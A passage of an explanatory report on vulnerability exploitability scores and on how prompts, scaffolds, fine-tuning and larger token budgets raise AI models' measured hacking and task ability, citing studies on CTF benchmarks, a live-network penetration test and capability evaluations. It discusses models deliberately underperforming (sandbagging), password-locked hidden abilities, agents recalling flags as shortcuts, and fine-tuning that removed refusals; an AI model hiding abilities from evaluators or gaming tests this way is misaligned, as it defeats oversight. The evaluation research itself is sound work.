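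Their second test was better suited to forecasting. They took all 1,226 flaws then in the KEV catalog and looked up each one's EPSS scores at the start of every month before CISA listed it. Only 244, or 19.9%, had ever reached 50%. Another 275 had no earlier score. Excluding those raises the share to about 26%, so EPSS still gave no strong warning for about three-quarters of the flaws it had scored.

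Like the cases of Ivanti and F5, this test selects by outcome. Starting from exploited flaws, it can measure recall but not precision, and it cannot show that the probabilities were wrong. Suppose EPSS correctly gave each of 1,000 flaws a 2% chance of exploitation. Attackers would exploit about 20 of them, and none of the 20 would ever have reached 50%. Small monthly chances also add up. If a flaw had a steady 5% chance each month, and the months were independent, the chance of exploitation within a year would be

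1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

Mell and Spring propose a similar calculation that combines a flaw's past EPSS scores to estimate whether attackers have already exploited it. Someone who treats any probability under 50% as safe can thus misjudge the risk even when the probability is correct.

### A score that changes with the evidence

CVSS scores and Microsoft's ratings are mostly based on analysis done before a flaw is public. More information usually follows, such as technical articles and proof-of-concept code. Suciu, Nelson and colleagues tested in *Expected Exploitability* (2021) whether a score that used this later information would predict exploits better. They collected 103,137 vulnerabilities published between 1999 and 2020 and searched for evidence that someone had built a functional exploit within a year of disclosure. They counted exploits in commercial hacking tools as well as those seen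 in attacks.

The existing scores predicted exploitability poorly. The researchers tried every cutoff for each score, predicting that all flaws at or above it were exploitable. Precision never exceeded 0.19 for the exploitability part of CVSS version 3, or 0.45 for Microsoft's index, which was tested on 1,100 flaws. Red Hat's severity rating, tested on 3,030 flaws in the company's products, did no better than Microsoft's index.

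Microsoft's 45% is well above the 27% of early 2009. The two figures are not directly comparable because the study covered many more flaws, but some of the difference probably comes from waiting a year and searching more widely for exploits. Some predictions that looked like false alarms in 2009 may have come true later.

CVSS could also badly underrate a flaw. CVE-2018-8174, an Internet Explorer vulnerability that attackers exploited, had an exploitability score of 1.6 out of about 4, lower than 91% of scores. Its score was low because analysts had judged that the attack was complex and required a user to open a page, and the formula multiplied the values for these two ratings.

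The researchers' own score, Expected Exploitability, comes from a neural network and is recomputed as more material becomes available. One of its most useful sources was the code of published proofs of concept. Earlier researchers had considered only whether a proof of concept existed, which is a poor predictor because many only crash the program. Suciu and colleagues also measured how complex the code was, reasoning that a flaw that is hard to trigger will be hard to exploit.

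Thirty days after disclosure, at a cutoff that caught 60% of the exploited flaws, the new score had a precision of 86%. The best earlier method, a classifier that drew on social media posts, reached 49%. An administrator who has to decide on the day of the patch does not get the full improvement. On the day of disclosure, an unexploited flaw outranked, on average, 44% of the exploited ones, compared with 14% ten days later. Customers who waited for the more accurate predictions were exposed in the meantime.

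### Why "not exploitable" is the less reliable label

When a study finds no exploit for a flaw, someone may still build one after the study ends, or may already have built one and kept it secret. As a result, "not exploitable" labels are wrong more often than "exploitable" ones. Suciu and colleagues treat this as label noise, the machine learning term for errors in the labels a model is trained on. Their correction assumes that almost no "exploitable" labels are wrong.

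Undisclosed exploits distort measurements of a rater's accuracy. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 flaws are exploitable and that a rater gives a high rating to 200 flaws, including 80 of the exploitable ones. Its true precision is 40%, and it misses 20 exploitable flaws. If a quarter of the exploits in each group stay secret, an outside observer sees only 60 hits, for a precision of 30%, and 15 misses. The rater then seems to raise more false alarms and miss fewer exploitable flaws than it really does.

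| | What is true | What an observer sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited flaws with a high rating | 80 of 200 | 60 of 200 |
| Exploited flaws with a low rating | 20 of 800 | 15 of 800 |

The undercount is probably worse for low-rated flaws than this example assumes. If a flaw was rated low because exploiting it would take great skill, few people will have built an exploit, and those who did have good reason to keep it to themselves. Defenders are also less likely to look for attacks on a flaw they consider harmless. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

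Exploitation is also harder to observe for some kinds of flaws than for others. The security company Symantec, one source of exploit data, had no product for Linux, so it could not report attacks there. To find out how much such gaps matter, Suciu and colleagues trained their model on data in which they had mislabelled every exploited flaw with a particular feature as unexploited. When they did this for cross-site scripting, a common flaw in websites, precision at 80% recall fell from 83% to 58%. A correction based on where the labels were unreliable brought it back up to 75%. But for six of the eight features they tried, precision fell by no more than five percentage points even without the correction.

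The KEV catalog is also incomplete. CISA includes a flaw only if it has a CVE number, a fix or workaround, and some relevance to US government systems or critical infrastructure. In December 2024 the catalog had 1,228 entries. A broader list kept by the security company VulnCheck contains 4,599, according to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026). Neither list can include attacks that nobody notices, and rare attacks are easy to miss. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all known exploited flaws never appeared in more than one in 5,000 organisations. An exploit that an espionage group uses against only a few targets could therefore be missing from every dataset discussed here.

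### The cost of each error

In 2009, Microsoft's top rating produced 30 false alarms and 11 correct warnings, or 2.7 false alarms for each correct warning, and no misses were observed. Accepting that many false alarms can be sensible if misses do more harm. Customers gained by acting on every top rating if a correct warning prevented more than 2.7 times the loss caused by an unnecessary rush to patch. An organisation that would lose 20 times as much from an attack as from a rushed patch should act whenever the chance of exploitation is above 5%, even though up to 95% of its alarms could then be false.

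Failing to predict exploitation can do widespread harm. Suciu and colleagues recall that experts did not initially include CVE-2017-0144 among the vulnerabilities they recommended patching first. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya worms used that flaw and infected millions of computers.

Raising every score could leave administrators with too many flaws to fix. Kenna Security and Cyentia calculated that if a company fixed every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more, only 32% of its work would go to flaws that mattered, and it would still miss 47% of them. A lower cutoff would catch more of these flaws but lengthen the list, and if the list included almost everything, administrators would again have to choose for themselves which flaws to fix.

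## How much do better tools, prompts and fine-tuning add to a model's measured ability?

Researchers can check whether an evaluation underestimated a model's ability by testing the same model again with better methods. If the score rises, the first score was too low by at least that amount. Some of the best-known gains are not a fair measure of what better methods add, because the researchers also switched to a newer model.

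### Prompts and tools

In 2024 Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of hacking tests that included tests of whether models could exploit buffer overflows in small programs. GPT-4 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored an average of 0.05 out of 1 on these, and Meta concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack or defence. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero, repeated the tests with a scaffold they called Naptime. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one attempt at each problem and 1.00 with ten. Barnett and Thiergart cite the rise from 0.05 to 0.71.

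Meta's test gave the model a program's source code and allowed it to reply only with the input that would trigger the flaw. The model could not write out its reasoning, which is largely how language models work through hard problems, and it could not run the program. Naptime allowed long reasoning and added a code lookup tool, Python for exact calculations, and a debugger that showed how the program handled each input.

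Extra attempts explain little of this gain. When Glazunov and Brand ran Meta's original prompt 20 times on each problem and kept the best answer, GPT-4 Turbo scored only 0.20.

On a second set of problems, about more complicated memory errors, the top score rose from 0.24 to 0.76. This improvement is less clear because Glazunov and Brand had also installed better crash detection, and they found that many problems had an easy solution Meta had not intended. After they removed that solution, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.55 in 20 attempts with Naptime, compared with 0.32 for Meta's prompt with the same crash detection and number of attempts. With a single attempt, Naptime lowered the score of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from 0.27 to 0.22.

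Tools can hinder a model, because it has to combine them correctly over many steps. They also take engineering time to build. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gained almost nothing from Naptime on the buffer overflow tests. It scored 0.21 in 20 attempts, against 0.19 with Meta's prompt.

Improving a prompt can take much less work than adding tools or fine-tuning. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, scored 0.26 with Naptime in 20 attempts. Glazunov and Brand then added one sentence telling it that the program contained a vulnerability it had to exploit, which the first prompt had left out, and the score rose to as much as 0.72. Most of the work in such a fix is reading transcripts to notice that the model has misunderstood the task.

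But more instructions don't always help. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) gave Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, two sets of security advice before it attacked 104 deliberately vulnerable websites. Codex did no better with either set than with its default prompt. The model had probably already learned most of this advice.

Naptime later became Big Sleep, which found a vulnerability in a widely used open-source program, according to Google Project Zero's *From Naptime to Big Sleep*. But the team thought a conventional bug-finding tool aimed at the same program would have been at least as effective. Since then, OpenAI's Astra has built working exploit chains against a hardened browser, so applying Meta's conclusion about 2024 models to current ones would be badly misleading.

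### Scaffolds and the choice among several attempts

InterCode-CTF consists of 100 "capture the flag" (CTF) hacking puzzles from a competition for high school students. In each puzzle, the solver has to recover a hidden piece of text. The benchmark's creators reported in 2023 that GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100, and Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81. A specialised scaffold called EnIGMA later reached 72 of 100. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), from the nonprofit Palisade Research, then reported a score of 81 out of 85, or 95%, without specialised interactive tools.

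The scaffold accounts for only part of the jump from 40% to 95%. Palisade also used newer models, GPT-4o for most steps and o1-preview for planning, and allowed five attempts at each puzzle. It dropped 15 puzzles that it considered unsolvable in its setup, which alone raises GPT-4's result from 40% to 47%.

Palisade's own tests allow a fairer comparison. With a basic scaffold, GPT-4o solved 26 of the 85 puzzles in one attempt and 43 in ten. With the final scaffold, and with GPT-4o also doing the planning, it solved 79 in five attempts. Better design therefore helped GPT-4o solve 36 more puzzles in half as many attempts.

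Many of the changes fixed faults in the basic scaffold. The basic scaffold showed the model only its last five commands and cut their output to 500 characters, so the model could soon lose sight of a clue it had found. It also stopped after ten commands, sometimes when the model had found the flag but not yet submitted it. The final scaffold showed the full history, allowed 30 turns and included common security tools. It used ReAct, a simple loop in which the model writes down a thought before each action, and added a planning step partway through.

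Several features contributed to the result. The agent solved three fewer puzzles when Palisade removed either the planning step or the extra software. It solved eight fewer, the largest drop, when Palisade removed a feature that made the model write its commands in a valid format. A more elaborate method called Tree of Thoughts, which explores several lines of attack in parallel, did no better than the simpler loop.

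The agent may have recalled some answers from memory, since it occasionally guessed flags that belonged to other puzzles. When Palisade asked it to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right, though seven of those puzzles may have been easy. Memorised answers cannot easily explain why GPT-4o went from 43 puzzles to 79, because it had the same memory in both tests. They matter more when readers treat the 95% score as a measure of hacking skill. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) warns that scoring by flags alone counts shortcuts and recalled answers as successful attacks.

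InterCode-CTF is now too easy to tell leading models apart. Researchers still use it to test small models that run on local machines, as in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026).

Why such a simple loop helps an already capable model is still an open question. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) suggests several reasons, including that the loop corrects errors. Mathematics systems that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked similarly. They kept a set of candidate solutions, expanded them and discarded those that failed a check.

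Making several attempts helps most when the evaluator or attacker can tell which one succeeded. If they can't, the simplest way to choose an answer is a vote, which works only if the right answer is the most common one. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of attempts and the same wrong answer in 50%. With enough attempts, a vote will almost always pick the wrong answer, so the score on that question falls from 40% with a single attempt to nearly zero.

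In 2024 METR built a GPT-4 agent that generated eight options for each action and used a second model, which METR had trained on 8,947 human ratings, to choose one. This roughly doubled the number of tokens the agent used. The selection step, together with better prompts and tools, raised the success rate on METR's 195 tasks from 30% to 38%, a difference small enough to be chance. With the same model, two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest agent.

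### Fine-tuning

The largest gain in METR's study came from OpenAI's further training of GPT-4. The version trained only to predict text completed 5% of the tasks. The version released in June 2023, which OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions, completed 30% with the same basic scaffold. METR found this gain comparable to that from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

Fine-tuning can increase a model's measured ability because it changes the model's parameters. It can make occasional behaviour routine, such as checking the result of a command before issuing the next one. Fine-tuning requires suitable training examples, computing time, people who know how to do it, and access to either the weights or a service through which the developer lets customers train the model.

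METR tentatively concluded that a model's ability is hard to raise dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work, but still expected substantial room for improvement. However, METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, which probably made OpenAI's training look more important than it was. METR could also fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's limited public service, so someone with the model's weights might have achieved more than 38%. Palisade's result later that year shows that scaffolds could still produce large gains on some tasks.

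OpenAI ran a more demanding test before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in 2025. The test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), was based on an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. OpenAI trained one version of the model to do as well as possible on biology tasks using a web browser, and another to do as well as possible on hacking puzzles.

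Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the modified model no longer refused questions. The model still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On the hardest hacking puzzles, the improvement was within the margin of error, and the model solved none of the simulated network challenges without hints. Three other techniques, including choosing the best of several proposed actions, added no more than four percentage points. In biology, taking a vote among the model's answers did not improve scores.

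The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tests, so there were no refusals to remove, and web browsing rarely helped. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as using time poorly or giving up too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in the skills needed to avoid them. This fits METR's earlier conclusion.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group judged the fine-tuned model below the High threshold in both fields. That is good evidence about an attacker using similar methods. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and their scaffolds simple, so they may have missed some of what the model could do.

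### Testing the techniques on hidden abilities

None of these studies could measure how much ability remained undiscovered, because nobody knew the model's full ability. Researchers can avoid this problem by deliberately hiding an ability, training a model to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. Since they know how well it does with the password, they can measure how much of that performance each technique recovers without it.

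In 2025, *The Elicitation Game* used this design to compare prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes the numbers inside a model as it runs to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. The researchers tested ordinary password-locked models and a new kind that hides the ability more firmly. They built the new kind by adapting circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing on chosen inputs.

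Prompting recovered the actual ability of both kinds of model on multiple-choice questions, but steering did not. Only fine-tuning recovered the firmly locked model's hidden ability to write code. Combining techniques also seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it.

If outside evaluators who can only send prompts try many of them on the firmly locked model and its coding score stays low, they might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it cannot write the code. They could not detect this mistake from multiple-choice results, because the same prompts may work on those questions. This may be because a multiple-choice answer needs only one correct choice, while a program needs many correct steps in a row.

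However, researchers chose these locks, so the results do not show how often a normal model has abilities that only fine-tuning can reach. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) argues that opening an easy lock mostly shows that the lock was weak. It notes that prompting and further training easily open ordinary password locks, and it builds test models that are harder to unlock. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that fine-tuning may work less well on a model that underperforms deliberately rather than because researchers locked it.

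### The same model in different scaffolds

Several studies from 2026 kept the model fixed and changed only the scaffold. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) preregistered the predictions and ran five models on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve web research, reading files and multi-step reasoning. Each model worked in three scaffolds: ReAct; one in which copies of the model planned, acted and rated the progress; and one in which the model wrote a complete plan before acting.

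The biggest difference was for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks, where it scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude runs interrupted by a technical fault. If those runs count as failures, the gap shrinks to 14 points. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the gap was only 6 points.

The two structured scaffolds raised Opus's results by similar amounts, but both had a search tool where the ReAct scaffold had a web browser, so the gains may have come from the tools rather than the structure. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which could have made the scaffolds' planning more useful than usual. The two structured scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them shows the effect of structure more clearly. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, scored 23% on the easier tasks when it had to plan everything first, 23 points lower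 than with its best scaffold.

A model's score often varies considerably with its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and prompts. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) analyses the public leaderboard of SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs. For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the gap between the best and worst results was typically 15.6 points. Repeat submissions of the same scaffold and model typically differed by 5.4 points, so chance and small updates explain only part of the gap. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared four scaffolds on only 15 customer service tasks and found differences of up to 27 points, equivalent to four tasks. ReAct was the worst scaffold for all three models tested.

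A scaffold that helps one model can hurt another. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports accuracy and cost. On GAIA, switching from a general scaffold to a specialised one improved some models and made others worse. On a set of scientific tasks, the specialised scaffold made every model more accurate and cheaper to run.

Scaffolds can also lower a score by withholding information or steering the model towards a poor method. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on questions about safe behaviour, such as avoiding bias. Two scaffolds changed the average score by less than a point. A third, which split each question into parts, lowered it by 7.3 points because it often dropped the multiple-choice options. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a similar problem on CORE-Bench, which tests whether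 models can reproduce published research. One scaffold led Claude Opus 4.5 to read results from images in 62% of runs, compared with 3% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. The resulting errors explain most of the first scaffold's lower accuracy.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) finds that changing the scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its overall score. For example, two scaffolds could each score 50% by solving different halves of the tasks. An attacker who tries both could then complete every task, while an evaluator who compares only the scores might conclude that the choice of scaffold doesn't matter.

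### When a benchmark hides the gain

Whether a better scaffold seems worthwhile also depends on the test. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) introduced ARTEMIS, a scaffold in which a supervisor directs many sub-agents and a separate component checks what they find. On Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, GPT-5 solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with a simpler scaffold, CyAgent. The researchers attributed the difference to chance.

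The researchers then tested the scaffolds on a university's live network of about 8,000 machines, with its permission. Scores depended on how serious the discovered flaws were and how hard they were to find and exploit. GPT-5 scored 53.2 with ARTEMIS, 38.6 with Codex and 19.4 with CyAgent. An evaluator with only the Cybench results would have seen no reason to build ARTEMIS.

Some of the gain came from running longer. ARTEMIS worked for the full ten hours that counted, while Codex stopped within 20 minutes and CyAgent within two hours. However, only 55% of the flaws ARTEMIS reported with GPT-5 were valid. Each scaffold had only one scored run on the network, so the exact differences are uncertain.

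Success in a simulation did not carry over to this network either. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that Incalmo, a scaffold for attacking whole networks, succeeded in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best single agent succeeded in three. But in Lin and colleagues' test, Incalmo found nothing. It followed a rigid sequence of tasks and got stuck while still exploring.

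### Do newer models need less elaborate scaffolds?

For many coding tasks, simple scaffolds seem to draw out about as much ability as commercial products. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared those two products with METR's own scaffolds. It measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code did better than METR's ReAct scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples, about what chance would produce. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's scaffold in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result.

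Both products normally work with a person who checks in on them, which may have put them at a disadvantage. At the end of many runs, GPT-5 in Codex offered further help even though there was no user. METR's own scaffolds were already competent, so the result does not mean that scaffolds have stopped mattering.

*Cochise* (2026), which describes a scaffold for security research, argues that models may absorb the skills that scaffolds used to supply, so the benefit of building an elaborate one is temporary. It also says that smaller models still gain from explicit structure on attacks that involve several machines. Dhakal and colleagues found that specialised security scaffolds can still add something, but that newer models did substantially better in the same plain Codex scaffold. The choice of plain agent also mattered. With GPT-5, Codex solved 70 of the 104 websites in each of two runs,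 while two rival coding agents solved between 46 and 58, though Codex cost about 2.3 times as much.

Scores on SWE-bench seem to support the same trend. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that GPT-4o scores between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Part of this narrowing is arithmetic, because a model that already solves 73% of the tasks has little room to improve. The better scaffold eliminated similar shares of the models' failures, about 20% for GPT-4o and 16% for the Claude models. The 16% probably overstates the scaffold's effect, since the lowest score belongs to Opus 4 and the highest to the newer Opus 4.5.

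Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the easier GAIA tasks, Anthropic's three models followed this pattern once the interrupted runs were excluded. On the harder tasks, Opus, the strongest of the three, had the largest gap. Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench in Claude Code, perhaps because Anthropic can train the model and the scaffold together. In *AgencyBench* (2026), proprietary models also did best in scaffolds from their own developers, although that comparison covered only ten scenarios.

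The evidence therefore supports using simpler scaffolds for tasks like those developers train their models on, such as ordinary programming. It is weaker for long or unfamiliar tasks, including many that matter for dangerous capability evaluations. Gundlach and colleagues recommend estimating a model's maximum ability by running it in several scaffolds and using the best result.

### Comparing gain and cost

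*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared several techniques on one small budget. The researchers tested an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, on 36 InterCode-CTF puzzles. They allowed eight hours on a single high-end processor, which cost less than $36, and no help from people or stronger models. The model could make more attempts, take more turns, rewrite its prompt after a failure, train on its own successful runs or redesign its scaffold.

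The basic agent solved 58% of the puzzles in one attempt. Rewriting the prompt, the best technique within the budget, raised the success rate by more than 40%, to above 81%. It required repeated attempts at the same puzzle, so some of the gain came from trying again. An attacker who gets only one chance at a live system would have to improve the agent beforehand, by training it or redesigning the scaffold, and both used more computing time.

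The table sets this result beside the others. The tests differ in difficulty, so the gains do not rank the techniques.

| Change | Model and test | Before | After | Reported cost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One sentence in the prompt | Gemini 1.5 Flash, buffer overflows | 26% | 72% | Almost none | Glazunov and Brand |
| Reasoning and tools | GPT-4 Turbo, buffer overflows | 5% | 71% | Not stated | Glazunov and Brand |
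| Better scaffold | GPT-4o, InterCode-CTF | 51% in ten attempts | 93% in five attempts | Weeks of design work | Turtayev and colleagues |
| Tools and a trained judge | GPT-4, METR's tasks | 30% | 38% (may be chance) | 8,947 human ratings, about twice the tokens | METR |
| Developer's further training | GPT-4, METR's tasks | 5% | 30% | Not public | METR |
| Best of five techniques | Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, InterCode-CTF | 58% | Above 81% | Under $36 | Wei and colleagues |
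| Fine-tuning on hacking puzzles | gpt-oss-120b, professional CTFs | – | Gain within the margin of error | Modelled on an attacker with at least $1 million | Wallace and colleagues |

The amount spent on a change does not reliably predict how much it raises measured ability. Some of the largest gains came from the cheapest changes, because the earlier tests had obvious faults, such as a prompt that left out the goal. A competent evaluator should find most of these faults. Once they are fixed, further gains seem to cost more and are harder to predict, as METR and OpenAI both found.

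A more accurate scaffold doesn't necessarily cost more to run. On the harder GAIA tasks, Starace found that a correct answer cost between $0.23 and $1.20, depending on the model and scaffold, and the cheapest combination was also the most accurate. Gundlach and colleagues found cases in which a different scaffold reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. In such cases, a group using the cheaper scaffold could get for $1,000 what would otherwise cost $100,000.

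Skilled labour has been the largest cost of building a good scaffold, and AI models can now do some of that work. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, raised its score by 17 to 22 percentage points by building its own scaffold. Scaffolds built by stronger models raised its score by up to 31 points. The best one corrected 1,717 of its errors but made 105 of its correct answers wrong. The models needed feedback on a set of practice tasks to build these scaffolds, and an attacker would also have to find or create such tasks.

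## How much does a larger computing budget add?

Building a better scaffold takes skill, but anyone with money can run an existing one for longer. Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use, to keep tests affordable and comparable. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at AISI (2026) measured how much ability tests miss because of these limits. They gave up to 12 models far larger budgets than usual on seven benchmarks.

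### How the study worked

Six models were tested on the five main benchmarks. Three were Anthropic Claude Opus models and three were from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. TerminalBench contains tasks done at a computer's command line, and SWE-Bench Pro contains repairs to real software. FrontierMath contains expert-level mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains specialist questions from many fields. HealthBench contains medical conversations, which a grader scores against doctors' criteria.

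For hacking, the researchers reused AISI's earlier runs of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag puzzles and five models on a cyber range called The Last Ones. A cyber range is a simulated computer network that models can attack safely, and a full attack on this one takes 32 steps.

Each attempt had a budget of 5 million to 100 million tokens, depending on the benchmark. The models could process only a limited amount of text at once, 200,000 tokens for some of them. When the record of an attempt passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary written by the model, so that the model could continue working.

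Models could also submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half of the attempts on the main benchmarks, they received oracle feedback on whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the attempt ended with the first fully correct answer. In the other half, they received only confirmation that each answer had been saved. All the hacking runs had oracle feedback.

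To avoid wasting compute on repetition, the researchers had a second model end an attempt when three or more submissions in a row gave essentially the same answer. They used one simple ReAct scaffold throughout, so their results are a lower bound on what a large budget can elicit.

### Success curves

A success curve shows the share of attempts that a model has solved by the time it has used t tokens. If there are N attempts, and attempt i first produces a correct answer after κᵢ tokens, then

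S(t) = (number of attempts with κᵢ ≤ t) / N

An attempt that never succeeds adds nothing at any budget.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a task, with a limit of 10 million tokens each. Three succeed, after 0.5 million, 2 million and 7 million tokens. The fourth uses all 10 million without success, and the fifth starts repeating itself and stops early. The success rate is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million. An evaluator who set the limit at 1 million tokens would have reported 20% instead of 60%.

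McFadyen and colleagues also measured how fast each curve was still rising at the budget limit B. They compared the score at the limit with the score at half of it, and converted the difference into percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens:

g = [S(B) − S(B/2)] / log₁₀ 2

In the example, g is (60 − 40) / 0.301, or about 66 points. This is the slope where the test stopped. It cannot be a forecast of the gain from the next tenfold increase in budget, because the model has only 40 points left to gain.

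The researchers counted a curve as still rising if g was at least 1 point, which is a low threshold. Each model made 355 attempts at the hacking puzzles, five at each of 71 puzzles, and two successes in the second half of the budget were enough to put g at 1.9. FrontierMath had only 12 problems, so a single late success was enough to meet the threshold.

Estimating low-budget scores from the early part of long attempts may also exaggerate the gain from a larger budget. METR (2026), in a review of ways to measure ability, notes that an agent may choose a different strategy for a day of work than for a week. A model that expects a long attempt may have made less progress after 1 million tokens than if it had known it had to finish by then.

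### Gains beyond the usual budget

The table shows the gains, averaged across models, that McFadyen and colleagues found when they raised the computing budget from the usual published level to their own limit. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the largest as the starting point.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Limit in the study | Average gain (points) | With oracle feedback | Without feedback |
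| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.9 | 11.4 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely from model to model. The FrontierMath figure is especially uncertain because it is based on few problems, and some of the newer models may have been trained on them.

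The study found small gains on software, but it measured only the effect of exceeding the published budgets for SWE-Bench Pro, which range from about 0.5 million to 16 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post from July 2026, reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. An evaluator at the low end of the usual range would therefore miss much more than 0.3 points. Readers often cannot tell which end of the range a score comes from, because 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked gave no token limit.

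On the hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, but the bar for "still improving" is low. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) is a better guide to the size of the effect. In its tests on some of AISI's private tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points.

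If each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by the same amount, each further gain takes twice as many extra tokens as the one before. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, or about 5.4 percentage points for each. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million.

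But these budgets still cost little. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid an average of about $10 per attempt and never as much as $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of 71 puzzles would cost $7,100, which a government institute, an AI company and many criminals can afford. Evaluators therefore already have the money to close most of the elicitation gap that a 50-million-token budget reveals. Some tests use far more tokens. AISI mentions one by the research group Epoch AI in which a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to rebuild existing programs from scratch.

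### Why newer models gain more

On the hacking puzzles, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, newer models generally gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens than older ones did. The other three benchmarks with enough tasks to analyse showed little or no such trend.

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress into three parts to find out what had changed. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves on at least two attempts, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and efficiency is how few tokens it needs to solve them.

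Newer models had more tasks within reach on every benchmark. The newest model was about 49 percentage points more likely than the oldest to have a hacking puzzle of average difficulty within reach. The difference was 63 points on FrontierMath but less than 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. Newer models were also more reliable on every benchmark except HealthBench. On the hacking puzzles, TerminalBench and FrontierMath, reach and reliability both improved most on the harder tasks.

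Extra tokens help a newer model more than an older one. If an older model lacks the skill for one step of a task, it will fail with 50 million tokens just as it did with 1 million. A newer model that can do every step but makes mistakes can use the extra tokens to find and correct them.

McFadyen and colleagues give efficiency a smaller role because it improved less consistently. They found no clear change on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, but a large improvement on hacking. On the 27 hacking puzzles that all ten models could solve, the newest model needed only about 40% as many output tokens as the oldest. A small budget therefore becomes more adequate for tasks that older models could already solve, but it cuts off attempts at the harder tasks that models have only just become able to solve.

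Progress is also uneven across tasks. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

More tokens are a poor substitute for a better model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes about 25 times as much compute when the model runs. It also finds that, for models from every release period, performance levels off past some number of tokens, although that number has grown over time. An attacker with an old model and a large budget will therefore reach this limit sooner than one with a new model.

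### How long a task can agents complete?

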